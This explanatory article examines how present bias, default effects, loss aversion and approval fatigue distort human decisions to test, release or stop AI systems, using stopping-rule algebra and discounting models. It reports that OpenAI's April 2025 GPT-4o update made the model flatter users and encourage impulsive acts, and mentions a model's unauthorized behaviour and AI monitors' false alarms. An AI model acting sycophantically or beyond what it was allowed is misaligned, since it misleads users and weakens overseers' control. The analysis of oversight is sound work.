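# Cognitive Biases in Human Oversight of AI: Present Bias, Default Effects and Loss Aversion

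## The decisions overseers make and what counts as a bias

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the supervision of an AI system by overseers, people with the authority to approve, refuse, test, release, change or stop the system or one of its actions. Laws and company policies rely on it as a safeguard. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires it for systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

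A bias is a tendency to depart from one's own aims in a predictable direction, and several biases affect oversight. Present bias is the tendency to give extra weight to immediate costs and benefits. Default effects are the tendency to accept whatever happens if nobody acts. Loss aversion is the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, and approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny as requests for approval pile up. An overseer with one of these biases may release a system too early, postpone a test or leave a faulty system running. It is hard to say how often that happens with AI, because most of the evidence comes from other settings.

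### Three overseers

A software developer asks a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs on its own, to tidy up a project. The agent repeatedly asks permission to edit a file, install a package or delete a folder, and the developer says yes or no each time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes users who keep approving such requests just to keep the agent going, and who stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that an agent can reach the right output for the wrong reasons, so to check properly, the user has to review how the agent worked as well as what it produced.

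At a company, the overseer is often a team deciding how long to test a model and whether to release it. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it was delaying a model named GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Jain said it had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorized behavior. Later that year, Anthropic moved the initial training of its next model from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with safety progress by then (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

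Some officials and operators can shut a system down. *Tilsyn stengte KI-system hos dansk politis e-tjeneste* (Støyva, 2026) reported in July 2026 that an oversight body had closed an AI system at PET, the Danish police intelligence service, after security problems came to light. A European Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). Article 14 of the AI Act requires that a person be able to halt a high-risk system with a stop button or something similar, but *The Law of Stop* (2026) finds that it does not specify who may order the halt, on what evidence, or what follows if the halt turns out to be wrong.

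### When to stop

To call any of these decisions biased, one needs a benchmark: the decision that would best serve the overseer's own stated aims, given what the overseer could know. For stopping a system the benchmark takes one line of algebra. Let p be the probability that the system has a serious fault, H the harm if it continues with the fault, and V the cost of stopping a system that is in fact sound. Letting the system run costs pH on average. Stopping it costs (1 − p)V on average, since the stop is a waste only if there was no fault. The overseer should therefore stop when

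pH > (1 − p)V, or equivalently p > V / (V + H).

With V = 1 and H = 4, the threshold is p = 0.20. At p = 0.15, the expected loss is 0.60 from running the system and 0.85 from stopping it, so the overseer should leave it on. At p = 0.25, the expected losses are 1.00 and 0.75, so the overseer should stop it, even though there is a three in four chance that nothing is wrong. H must be net of any loss that stopping causes when the fault is real. If stopping causes a loss of 1 whether or not there is a fault, H drops from 4 to 3 and the threshold rises to 0.25.

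Two teams that face the same p, H and V should make the same choice, even if one has spent a hundred times as much on its system, because only future costs count. If a halted system would need rebuilding before it could run again, V should include the cost of the rebuild.

*Removable Defects* (2026) traces the rule to Chow's work of 1957 and 1970 on when a decision-maker should decline to decide, and concludes that the threshold has to change with the stakes. If H is 99 instead of 4, the threshold falls from 20% to 1%. A California state report of November 2026 recommends letting officials halt a model at once on "compelling evidence" of an imminent catastrophic threat, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, though the legislature would have to approve the power first. If officials took "compelling" to mean "more likely than not", their threshold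 would be 50%, which is correct only when V equals H, that is, when a wrongful shutdown is as bad as the catastrophe. A high bar has some justification, because a mistaken or abusive state order does damage that a developer's own pause does not, but V would have to be enormous to justify a threshold of 50%.

By the same rule, an overseer can stop a system too often, and would have been right to ignore some of the alarms in *RESCUE* (2026). The paper tested alarms on robots run by AI models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. With one model, the monitor caught 88% of failures, but acting on every alarm would have done more good than harm only if the false alarm rate stayed below about 1%, and the actual rate was 7.25%. With another model, the limit was 0.45% and the actual rate was 7.04%. The monitor also caught failures late, which reduced how much a stop could help.

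*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found much the same trade-off with language models as the overseers. Showing them a long account of how the work was done made them more likely to flag good work as faulty. When missed errors and false alarms were weighted equally, the expected cost rose from 202 to 300 units. The longer account broke even only when a missed error was weighted about fifteen times as heavily as a false alarm.

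### Four things that look like a bias

A bad outcome does not show that a decision was bad. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, give the example of someone who takes an umbrella because of a reasonable forecast and then sees no rain. They argue that researchers can attribute a loss to bias only if a rational person with the same information could have found the better choice. Participants therefore need to know the odds, or be able to learn them, and know how their choices will be scored. Of 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that claimed to find flawed human choices, only 10 met this standard in at least one condition.

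In *AI, Meet Human*, Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024) describe oversight as a function that takes the case, the machine's output and the overseer's expertise as inputs and returns "accept" or "reject". If the decision changes while these inputs stay fixed, for example because someone has pre-selected "accept", there is reason to suspect a bias, but four other explanations need to be ruled out.

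One is random error, which scatters an overseer's judgments so that some land on the wrong side of the threshold. The number of mistakes of each kind doesn't show whether the overseer leans one way. Suppose the threshold is 0.20 and an overseer gets one case in ten wrong, with no leaning either way. If 90 systems have p = 0.10 and 10 systems have p = 0.30, the overseer will wrongly stop about nine and wrongly run about one. This looks like excessive caution, but it results only from the mix of cases. The test for bias is whether one kind of mistake is more frequent among cases equally far from the threshold on either side. A developer who answers hundreds of permission requests makes enough decisions for this test, but an official who orders one shutdown in a career does not.

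*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) divides the losses in AI-advised decisions more finely. It compares the person with an ideal decision-maker who, when the person and the AI disagree, follows the AI as often as the person does. The ideal decision-maker's remaining loss comes from relying on the AI too much or too little, and the rest of the person's loss has other causes.

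Missing information can produce the same behaviour as a bias. Suppose the developer approves deleting a folder because the request showed its name but not that it held the only copy of the data. If a careful person who saw the same screen would also have approved, the missing information explains the mistake. The case is less clear when the information was one click away, because failing to look can itself be a bias.

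People most often mistake private incentives for a bias, or perhaps prefer to. Suppose the harm of 4 falls mostly on the public and the company would bear only 1 of it. The company's private threshold is then 1/(1 + 1), or 0.50, so it will run a system with a 35% chance of a serious fault without making any error about its own interests. The test is whether the decision would change if the overseer had to bear the whole harm. If it would, awareness training does not address the problem, and liability comes closer to doing so. Incentives also affect individual overseers. As Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) observe in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, an overseer who must file a report after every override has a reason to let a doubtful output pass.

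The direction of the incentive is not always obvious. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei wrote of "costly delays" from Anthropic's pauses, yet the company's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day he announced the latest one. A company's stated aims also matter. If it says it aims to protect the public, its own benchmark includes harm to the public, and it misses that benchmark if it releases a system at 35%, whatever the cause.

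Finally, an overseer may sensibly choose not to check a request. Suppose that, on the same scale, the effort of a check counts as 0.01 and a harmful request does a harm of 4. If the check catches half of all faults and one request in a thousand is harmful, checking prevents 0.001 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.002 of harm on average. This is less than the effort, so skipping the check is correct. If one request in fifty were harmful, checking would prevent 0.04 and be worth the effort. The test for bias is therefore whether the overseer checks more when faults become more likely or the harm grows. Sterz and colleagues accept that it is rational to look away from a system that works reliably, but they add that a long run without bad consequences can turn into "learned carelessness". An overseer in that state would fail the test.

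### What an effective overseer needs

In the same paper, Sterz and colleagues take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and hold that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions are met. *Causal power* is the ability to affect the system or its consequences; a broken stop button gives none. *Epistemic access* is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including which action would reduce the risk. *Self-control* is the ability to decide on any available course of action and follow through. Someone who monitors a fleet of self-driving vehicles and gets so bored that their mind wanders lacks it. *Fitting intentions* means wanting to reduce the risk, with due regard for other interests. A hiring manager who must also check the fairness of the hiring software has conflicting aims. All four conditions come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

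They argue that automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output instead of checking it, threatens three of the four conditions. They do not assess present bias, default effects or loss aversion, so those rows of the table are inferences from the definitions. The row for approval fatigue draws on what they say about exhaustion.

| Bias | Condition under threat | How |
|---|---|---|
| Present bias | Self-control | The overseer decides to run a test and keeps putting it off |
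| Default effects | Self-control | The overseer never makes a choice that they would make if asked |
| Loss aversion | Fitting intentions | The cost of stopping weighs more than the overseer's aims justify |
| Approval fatigue | Epistemic access, self-control | The overseer stops reading the requests |
| Automation bias | Epistemic access, self-control, fitting intentions | The machine's answer replaces the overseer's own check |

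None of the five takes away causal power, the condition that a stop button secures. The AI Act asks for more than a stop button and names automation bias, but Sterz and colleagues find the mention out of place because automation bias is only one of many relevant biases. They also find little in the Act that corresponds to fitting intentions.

### Why lists of biases are a weak guide

*Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (Roy-Stang and Davies, 2025) comes closest to working through a catalogue of biases for AI developers, safety researchers and policymakers, and it shows why this approach is of limited use. Researchers have named over 200 biases, some of which are the same bias under different names, and nobody has a scientific way to group them. Roy-Stang and Davies chose biases from existing lists by perceived relevance, dropping those for which they found weak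 evidence or no convincing example. Their twenty headings, which range from the availability heuristic to the illusion of control, do not include present bias, default effects, loss aversion, the sunk-cost effect or automation bias.

In *BIASeD*, Gulati, Lozano and colleagues (2022) also selected twenty biases, with the design of AI systems in mind. They included the preference for immediate rewards and the preference for the current state of affairs. The two lists share only framing, anchoring and the conjunction fallacy (judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone).

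The overlaps are a nuisance, but a bigger problem is that some entries don't specify the direction of the error. Roy-Stang and Davies suggest that vivid examples could make people see AI as more or less dangerous than it is, and their entry on optimism also covers pessimism. These entries may well be accurate, but readers can't use them to predict whether a given overseer will be too cautious or too hasty.

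Evidence on overseers themselves is scarce. Much of the review proposes experiments, and it calls for field research where people make decisions about AI. Gulati and colleagues thought it unclear whether the familiar biases hold when people deal with AI systems. More recently, in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026), people played a game alongside several AI agents, learned the results late, and tended to blame bad outcomes on one of the agents. This is a measured bias in people working with AI, but in a game rather than in a decision to release or stop anything.

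It is more useful to start from the stopping rule and ask where a distortion could enter. Approval fatigue and automation bias make the estimate of p unreliable because the overseer has stopped checking. Loss aversion inflates V. Default effects can lead the overseer to a decision before anyone compares the two sides of the rule. Present bias shrinks H because the downside of stopping is immediate, while any harm would come later.

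## Present bias and the postponed test or shutdown

Present bias raises the threshold for stopping a system. An overseer who counts later harm at only a fraction β of its size replaces H with βH in the stopping rule, and so stops the system only when p > V / (V + βH). With V = 1, H = 4 and β = 0.6, the threshold rises from 20% to 29%.

That calculation treats the decision as a single choice between stopping now and never stopping. Overseers can usually also postpone the decision, which makes present bias more harmful. Every week, an overseer can sincerely intend to run a test or shut a system down the following week, and never do it.

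### Why plans reverse

Economists' standard model of choices over time is exponential discounting. An outcome worth x that is t periods away counts as δ^t · x today, where δ (delta) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures patience. A person choosing between x at time t and y at a later time t + τ compares δ^t · x with δ^(t+τ) · y. Dividing both by δ^t leaves a comparison of x with δ^τ · y, which doesn't depend on t. The passing of time alone therefore never changes which option an exponential discounter prefers (Cheung, 2024).

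Quasi-hyperbolic discounting adds one parameter. An outcome today counts in full, and an outcome t periods away counts as βδ^t of its value. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2021), in *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias*, credit the model to Laibson (1997) and O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999). A stream of outcomes u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on is then worth

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …).

If β is 1, this is exponential discounting. If β is below 1, there is an extra drop in value between today and the next period, but none between any two later periods. As long as both x and y lie in the future, β shrinks both by the same factor and cancels out. Once x is available today, β shrinks only y, and the person may change their mind even though nothing else has changed.

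The term "quasi-hyperbolic" comes from hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight on an outcome falls with its delay t as 1/(1 + t), steeply at first and then more gently. The β–δ model replaces that curve with a single step, which makes the algebra much easier.

### A test that is always due next week

Suppose a safety test takes 10 units of work and disruption, and each week of delay adds 3 units of expected harm because people keep using an untested system. Let δ = 1, so that β is the only source of discounting. The benchmark is to test today, for a total of 10 units, because the total rises to 13 if the test is delayed by one week and 16 if it is delayed by two.

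An overseer with β = 0.6 is planning a week ahead. A test next week counts as a burden of 0.6 × 10 = 6, and a test the week after counts as 0.6 × 13 = 7.8, so the overseer schedules the test for next week. When next week comes, a test that day counts as the full 10, while a test one week later still counts as 7.8, so the overseer postpones. The same comparison the following week leads the overseer to postpone again.

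In general, the overseer postpones when β(10 + 3) < 10, that is, when β is below about 0.77. At β = 0.9, waiting a week counts as 11.7, which is more than 10, so the overseer tests at once. The threshold is slightly lower if the overseer feels the harm of 3 in the same week as the delay, because β no longer discounts that harm and the condition becomes 3 + 10β < 10, or β < 0.70. Overseers who feel the harm promptly are therefore somewhat less prone to postpone.

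The story goes back to a parcel that the economist George Akerlof had to post. As *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) retells it, each day's delay caused a small loss and posting the parcel would take an afternoon's effort, so every day he resolved to do it the next day. It went out months later, when a friend offered to include it in a larger shipment. The paper's condition for endless delay is (1/β − 1)c > x, where c is the effort of posting and x is the daily loss, which is the same inequality as for the safety test.

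At β = 0.6, the outcome depends on whether the overseer can foresee their own behaviour. A naive overseer believes each week that they will run the test the following week. After a year of delay, they have accepted 156 of expected harm to postpone a cost of 10.

A sophisticated overseer knows that next week's decision will also be present-biased, so they ask when the test would really happen if they skipped it today. Waiting one week counts as 7.8, two weeks as 9.6 and three weeks as 11.4, compared with 10 for testing today, so they will accept a delay of two weeks but not three. One plan they would keep to is to test every third week if the test is still outstanding. They go ahead in a testing week because skipping would mean a three-week wait, and they wait in the other weeks because the test is only one or two weeks off. Depending on which week the cycle begins, the test happens today,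 next week or the week after, at a total cost of 10, 13 or 16.

Sophistication limits the damage in this example but does not remove the bias. It also gives the overseer a reason to want a commitment device, such as a deadline that someone else enforces. A naive overseer sees no need for one.

A delay by itself is poor evidence of present bias. An exponential discounter with δ = 0.7 per week would also postpone the test, since 0.7 × 13 = 9.1. But someone that impatient would value an outcome a year away at about a hundred-millionth of its size, and would never have planned to test. The sign of present bias is that the overseer schedules a test and then doesn't run it when the date arrives, even though the costs and risks haven't changed. If the test has become more expensive in the meantime, or a colleague has found a good reason to think the system safe, the overseer may be right to change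 the plan.

### Stopping too late and releasing too early

Deciding when to shut down an AI system is what mathematicians call a stopping problem, in which a person can at each moment either act, which ends the matter, or wait. Huang and Nguyen-Huu (2015), in *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience*, illustrate such problems with a smoker who has a fixed time left to live. Quitting is unpleasant, and the unpleasantness grows by a factor of about 1.65 per unit of time (say, a year). A smoker who never quits avoids the unpleasantness of quitting but suffers the final, largest amount of it in a painful death.

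The example uses the hyperbolic weight 1/(1 + t) rather than β and δ, but the mechanism is similar. If quitting today costs 1, quitting in one year counts as 1.65/2 = 0.82 and in two years as 2.72/3 = 0.91, so the best plan is to quit in exactly one year. The same calculation gives the same answer each year until less than a year is left, when the best plan is not to quit at all. If the smoker began with ten years, the final cost is about 148 times what quitting at the start would have cost.

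An overseer may be in a similar position with an AI system that more and more people depend on. Suppose the cost of withdrawing it grows by 30% every month. With δ = 1, the overseer postpones whenever 1.3β < 1, again a β below 0.77. After twelve months, withdrawal costs about 23 times as much as it did at first.

Unlike the smoker, an overseer may learn something by waiting, such as a test result due on Thursday that could settle whether the system is faulty. Waiting is then sensible if the result could change the decision and the system does little harm before it arrives. It is more suspicious if the overseer would have to shut the system down whatever the result, or if Thursday's result becomes a reason to wait for the next one.

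Real smokers do not behave quite like the one in the example. *Time's Influence* (Gülüm Taş, Maknoon and Rezaei, 2026), a systematic review of biases in decisions over time, reports a French study in which present-biased people were no more likely than others to take up smoking but quit later in life, after more failed attempts. An overseer, too, is probably more likely to act late and haltingly than never to act.

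Present bias can also make people stop too early. Another of Huang and Nguyen-Huu's examples concerns managers who want to sell an unprofitable insurance company whose value fluctuates at random. Here stopping means selling, which brings in money. At the outset, a manager who discounts hyperbolically plans to sell when the value reaches √(1 + s), where s is the time that has passed, so the asking price would double after three units of time. But a naive manager makes a new plan at every moment, and each new plan sets the price for selling immediately at 1. The manager therefore sells as soon as the value reaches 1, often much sooner than intended.

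Releasing a model is more like the sale than like quitting smoking. Suppose that a release brings an immediate benefit of 10, followed by expected harm of 6, and that one more week of testing would cut the harm to 2. The benchmark is to test, since 10 − 2 = 8 is better than 10 − 6 = 4. An overseer with β = 0.6 agrees in advance, when testing counts as 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 and releasing as 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. On the planned release day, releasing counts as 10 − 0.6 × 6 = 6.4 and testing still counts as 4.8, so the overseer releases the model. An overseer with any β below 10/14, or about 0.71, would do the same.

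The same person can therefore release a system too early and withdraw it too late. The temptation depends on when the rewards reach them personally. Revenue that arrives over the following year is a weak temptation, but relief at being finished and praise from the chief executive come the same afternoon.

### Task graphs and the price of delay

Most safety reviews have several steps and more than one way to complete them. Kleinberg and Oren represent such a project as a task graph, in which each point is a state of progress and each arrow is a piece of work that takes some effort. At each point, a person adds up the effort on every route to the finish, counting the next piece of work in full and multiplying everything after it by β. They take one step along the route that seems to need the least effort, then calculate again. Kleinberg and Oren set δ = 1 and assume that the person is naive.

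One of their graphs has three routes, which could represent three ways for an overseer to organise a review. The table gives the costs with β = 0.5.

| Route | Cost of each step | True total | How it looks at the start | How it looks after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard work first | 16, 2, 2 | 20 | 18 | no longer available |
| Even work | 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 16 | 12 |
| Hard work last | 8, 2, 16 | 26 | 17 | 10 |

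The overseer begins with the even route because it looks easiest. After the first step, leaving the hard work until last looks easier, so they switch. Their total effort comes to 26, the highest of the three routes, and they would not have chosen this route at the outset.

Present bias can also make people abandon work they have begun. In another of Kleinberg and Oren's examples, a project has a first step that takes 1 unit of effort, a second that takes 4 and a reward of 7 at the end. With β = 0.5, future effort and rewards count for half, so the project looks worthwhile at the start, when the effort seems to be 1 + 2 = 3 and the reward 3.5. Once only the second step remains, its effort counts as the full 4 while the reward still counts as 3.5, and the person gives up. An audit that an overseer starts and then drops takes more effort than no audit and finds nothing. Taking options away can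 help, as in Kleinberg and Oren's example of a student who finishes a course only because the instructor sets an interim deadline.

Present bias can make the loss from postponing a task grow exponentially with the number of chances to postpone it. Suppose a person can either finish a task now or wait, waiting takes no effort, and each step of waiting multiplies the effort of finishing by μ. If μ is smaller than 1/β, they wait every time. After n steps, a task that would have taken 1 unit of effort takes μⁿ. At β = 0.6, this can happen even when the effort grows by a factor of up to 1.66 at every step.

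Conversely, Kleinberg and Oren prove that if the loss in a large task graph is exponential, the graph must contain a big copy of Akerlof's problem, a long chain of points with a way to the finish from each. Losses on that scale need many successive opportunities to put the work off. A review that can be postponed only once or twice may still go badly, but the delays cannot cause exponential losses.

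*Procrastination with Variable Present Bias* (Gravin, Immorlica and colleagues, 2016) addresses an implausible feature of the model. With a fixed β, someone facing a problem like Akerlof's either acts at once or waits as long as the rules allow. The paper's model instead draws a new bias every day. In its examples, a person has no bias on one day in three, and on the other days inflates immediate costs threefold, equivalent to a β of one third. Applied weekly to the safety test above, this gives an average delay of two weeks and an average total cost of 16, which seems much more realistic for an office than endless postponement.

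Varying the bias doesn't remove the danger. If the task becomes twice as hard with each day of delay, the expected effort still grows exponentially, because the rare long delays make the task so much harder. The growth is at most linear if the remaining work never becomes harder than at the start. This suggests asking whether any given safety task gets harder when someone postpones it. Withdrawing a system probably does if customers keep building on it, while running a test on a fixed set of questions probably doesn't.

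Small differences in β can matter a great deal. *The Price of Uncertainty in Present-Biased Planning* (Albers and Kraft, 2017) describes two runners preparing for a race, Alice with a β just below one half and Bob with a β just above it. Alice picks an easy training routine and keeps to it, for a total effort of 15. Bob, who is slightly less biased, starts the better but harder routine, switches in the second week and ends up with a total effort of 20. The best plan would have taken 13. Even if a company could measure its overseers' β precisely, it could not use a ranking by β to predict which of them will do worst.

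### How large β is

*A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) pools 86 studies and provides the best current estimates of β. For money, β is 0.938 after a correction for selective reporting, the habit of publishing the estimates that show an effect. For non-monetary rewards, it is 0.750, with no sign of selective reporting. The last column of the table uses these figures to calculate the weekly harm below which a naive overseer would keep postponing a safety test that costs 10. The formula is 10(1 − β)/β.

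| Reward | β | 95% interval | Weekly harm that the overseer would let pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 0.938 | 0.905 to 0.972 | below 0.66 (0.29 to 1.05) |
| Non-monetary | 0.750 | 0.643 to 0.857 | below 3.33 (1.67 to 5.55) |

Tests and shutdowns burden overseers mainly with effort and unpleasantness, so an estimate of β for effort would be the most useful. Cheung and colleagues find more present bias for effort than for money, but less than for consumption. Since the estimate of 0.750 pools effort with consumption, β for effort is presumably between 0.75 and 0.94. An average person would then postpone the test if a week's delay did harm equal to a few per cent of the test's burden, and would do it at once if the harm equalled half. At the 30% used in the worked example, it is uncertain whether they would postpone. The β of 0.6 that makes the example so dramatic is below the whole interval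 for non-monetary rewards, so it describes someone more biased than average.

These figures differ from those in the same economists' 2021 version, which covered 62 papers and in which β was 0.82 for money and 0.66 for other rewards before any correction. They noted then that published estimates for money were drifting towards 1 over the years, and that 36% of them showed no significant bias and 7% showed a bias towards the future.

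The drift reflects a dispute over whether experiments with money measure present bias at all. In the early 2000s most behavioural economists took the bias for granted. Then several careful experiments made early and late payments equally convenient and trustworthy, and found no present bias for money. Critics of the older experiments also objected that people do not consume money on the day they receive it. Someone who chooses 10 dollars today over 11 next month may not spend either amount until the summer, so the choice is weak evidence of how much they value pleasure now.

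Those who think present bias is real reply that the careful experiments may have removed it, because researchers often delayed even the "immediate" payment slightly to make all payments equally convenient. *How Soon is Now*, a laboratory experiment in Kenya with 494 participants, tests this by paying some people straight after the session and others at the close of the same business day. *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021) examined 220 estimates from experiments in which people divide a reward between two dates at various interest rates, and found that the delay before the "immediate" payment affected the estimates. It also mentions an experiment by Augenblick in which a delay of a few hours substantially reduced present bias.

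If the bias does fade within hours, its effect on oversight depends heavily on when people decide. A manager who decides on Monday whether the team will test on Friday should show almost none of it, while the engineer who has to start the test at six on Friday evening should show much more.

Present bias may also depend on certainty. In *Temptation*, Reddinger (2025) had workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tedious tasks between two weeks. They made some choices two days ahead and others just before the work began. Present bias was far greater when the immediate consequence was certain. This is worrying for safety work, because the effort of a test is certain and the harm it might prevent is not.

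Nobody seems to have measured β in people overseeing AI. The review by Gülüm Taş and colleagues covers 78 empirical studies of present bias in fields such as personal finance, health, energy use and farming, and none concerns the supervision of AI systems. Its search dates from November 2023, and no later experiment on present bias in AI oversight is known.

The closest parallel to a postponed safety test in that review is medical screening, where people also accept a nuisance now to find a problem that would hurt them later. In a Korean study, people who discounted the future heavily were less likely to intend to be screened for lung cancer. This is a correlation, and it concerns discounting in general, so it doesn't distinguish present bias (β) from plain impatience.

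Overseers may be more or less present-biased than the people in these studies. Companies often decide as teams, and the review cites an experiment in which married couples showed less present bias when they decided together than when they decided alone. But the 2021 meta-analysis found more present bias in the general adult population than in university students, on whom many of the estimates rest. Incentives also differ, because participants in an experiment bear the later consequences themselves, while much of the later harm from a postponed test falls on others. That would delay the test even if the overseer had no present bias (β = 1).

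### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A 2025 release shows how hard it is to diagnose present bias from the outside. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI gave a full account a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

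OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that together the changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Before launch, its standard evaluations looked good, as did A/B tests comparing the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users. Some expert testers, however, said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company launched on the basis of the positive results despite the testers' impressions, a decision it now calls "the wrong call".

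Present bias could explain the decision, since the drawbacks of holding the update back would have been immediate and the harm to users came later. It could also explain the missing test, since OpenAI was already researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made that work part of its launch process. However, nobody is known to have scheduled a sycophancy test and then put it off, and a company may also fail to build a test because it misjudges the risk.

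In its earlier and shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", meaning the user ratings on which it had trained the model. The phrase is easy to misread as a description of present bias in the company's own decisions. A training signal that rewards immediate approval can produce a flattering model even if everyone who signs off the release has a β of 1.

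The withdrawal also gives little support to a diagnosis of present bias. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday, concluded by Sunday that the model was misbehaving, changed its standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. We would expect a strongly present-biased overseer to have delayed. This is only weak evidence against the bias, though, because stopping was easy with the old version ready to use, and the complaints had made the harm immediate.

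The role of competition is harder to assess. OpenAI names no rival or deadline, but a company has little reason to admit publicly that it was racing. OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it proactively, which is mild evidence that it was not responding to a competitor. Competitive pressure could still have shaped the process earlier by making quick releases normal and new tests a low priority, and we could not tell that from the company's account.

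Weak evidence explains the launch better, though OpenAI also misread the evidence it had. People tend to like being flattered, so a sycophantic model would probably do well in a test of whether users like it. The good A/B results were therefore almost no help in judging whether the model was sycophantic, while the testers' unease was some evidence that it was.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the chance of a serious behavioural fault was 5% before any testing, and that testers are three times as likely to complain about a faulty model as about a sound one. Their complaints raise the chance to about 14%. If the decision-makers then treat good A/B results as three times as likely for a sound model as for a faulty one, the chance falls back to 5%. With a threshold of 10%, OpenAI should have held the update back based on the complaints alone but released it after counting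 the A/B results this way, so the decision can change without any discounting of the future.

Internal records could overturn this judgement. If they showed that staff had planned a sycophancy test for the spring and kept postponing it to the next update, with no change in its cost or in their view of the risk, present bias would become the better explanation for the missing test. A launch date brought forward after a rival's announcement would point to competition. OpenAI has since said that it will treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results look good. That is a sensible remedy for misread evidence, but it would do less for a present-biased overseer, who could agree with the new rule and still find a reason to put off applying it until the next update.

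## Safety commitments made in advance and revised later

An overseer who agrees to a safety rule in January can still find a reason to set it aside in June. A sophisticated overseer expects this, and so has a reason to set up a commitment device in January, while the effort of following the rule is still far off, to restrict what they can choose in June.

### Removing an option, charging a penalty, setting a deadline

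In the earlier example, a safety test carries a burden of 10 units, plus 3 for each week of delay. An overseer with β = 0.6 puts it off on the scheduled day because doing it a week later, at 13 units, counts as only 0.6 × 13 = 7.8.

They could remove the option of waiting, for example by having engineers set the system to go offline on that day unless someone has run the test. They could also agree to a penalty for skipping it. A penalty due that day has to exceed 10 − 7.8 = 2.2 units. If the penalty is due a week later, the overseer also discounts it by β, so it has to exceed 2.2/0.6, or about 3.7 units.

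A deadline limits how long an overseer can delay a test. Suppose it is three weeks away. A naive overseer waits until the deadline forces the test, at a total cost of 19, which is still much better than never testing. A sophisticated overseer knows that they would skip the test in weeks one and two, so waiting today means testing in week three. They count the cost of that as 11.4, which is more than the 10 for testing now, so they test today.

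Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016), in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, extended the task graphs of Kleinberg and Oren to people who foresee their own bias. They prove that a sophisticated person never uses more than 1/β times the effort of the best plan, however long the project. With β = 0.75, that is at most a third more. For people who know they are biased but underestimate the bias, losses can grow exponentially, as they can for naive people. The paper cites evidence that most people underestimate their bias in this way. People who overestimate their bias keep a limit on their losses, so it is safer to base a safety rule on a pessimistic view of one's future self.

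Sophistication can lead to worse decisions when the temptation is a reward. Suppose that releasing a model today is worth 1 unit by the overseer's own aims, that each month of further testing multiplies this by 1.9, and that the model must be released by the fourth month, when it would be worth 6.86. With β = 0.5, an overseer in the third month values next month's 6.86 at only 3.43, so they release the model for 3.61. A sophisticated overseer foresees this in the second month, values the 3.61 at 1.81, and would release for 1.90 instead. In the first month, they foresee that too, value the 1.90 at 0.95, and release immediately for 1. A naive overseer expects to wait until the fourth month but releases in the third, getting 3.61 instead of 1.

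A ban on release in the third month solves the problem. The overseer in the second month then compares 1.90 with 3.43 and waits. The overseer in the first month also waits, and the model is released in the fourth month. A ban on release in the first month would only delay the release to the second.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove a general version of this. In any task graph with n points, where n is larger than 1/β, and for any k above 2, someone can delete at most a fraction 2/k of the arrows so that a sophisticated person collects at least 1/n^k of the best possible reward. Without deletions, the shortfall can be exponential in n. The theorem has limited practical use. With ten points and k = 4, it allows the deletion of up to half the arrows and guarantees only one ten-thousandth of the best reward. It also assumes that someone knows the whole graph and can choose the right deletions.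 The practical lesson is that a few well-chosen bans can provide most of the benefit. A deadline is one such ban, because it deletes every later date.

Higher stakes can undo a commitment. In another of the paper's examples, restated here with β = 0.5, a review takes 3 units of effort to prepare. The reviewer can then finish it at once for 3 more, or put it off and finish later for 5. If the finished review is worth 9, which counts as 4.5, the reviewer would abandon a late review. They know this, so the threat of losing the whole review works as a deadline, and they prepare it and finish on time. If it is worth 10, a late finish becomes just worthwhile, so the reviewer would put it off. At the start, the whole job then counts as 3 + 2.5 = 5.5 against a benefit of 5, so they never begin. If it is worth 11, they begin, put off the finish and use 8 units of effort instead of 6.

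### Penalties that fail

Albers and Kraft (2017), in *On the Value of Penalties in Time-Inconsistent Planning*, compared penalties with bans for naive people. A penalty larger than the reward for finishing has the same effect as a ban, so penalties are at least as powerful. They can also keep a person working for a reward up to 1/β times smaller than bans would require. This is because a naive person may keep working only because they expect to take an easy way out next week. A ban removes that expectation, whereas a small penalty stops them from taking the easy way out today but still lets them expect to take it later.

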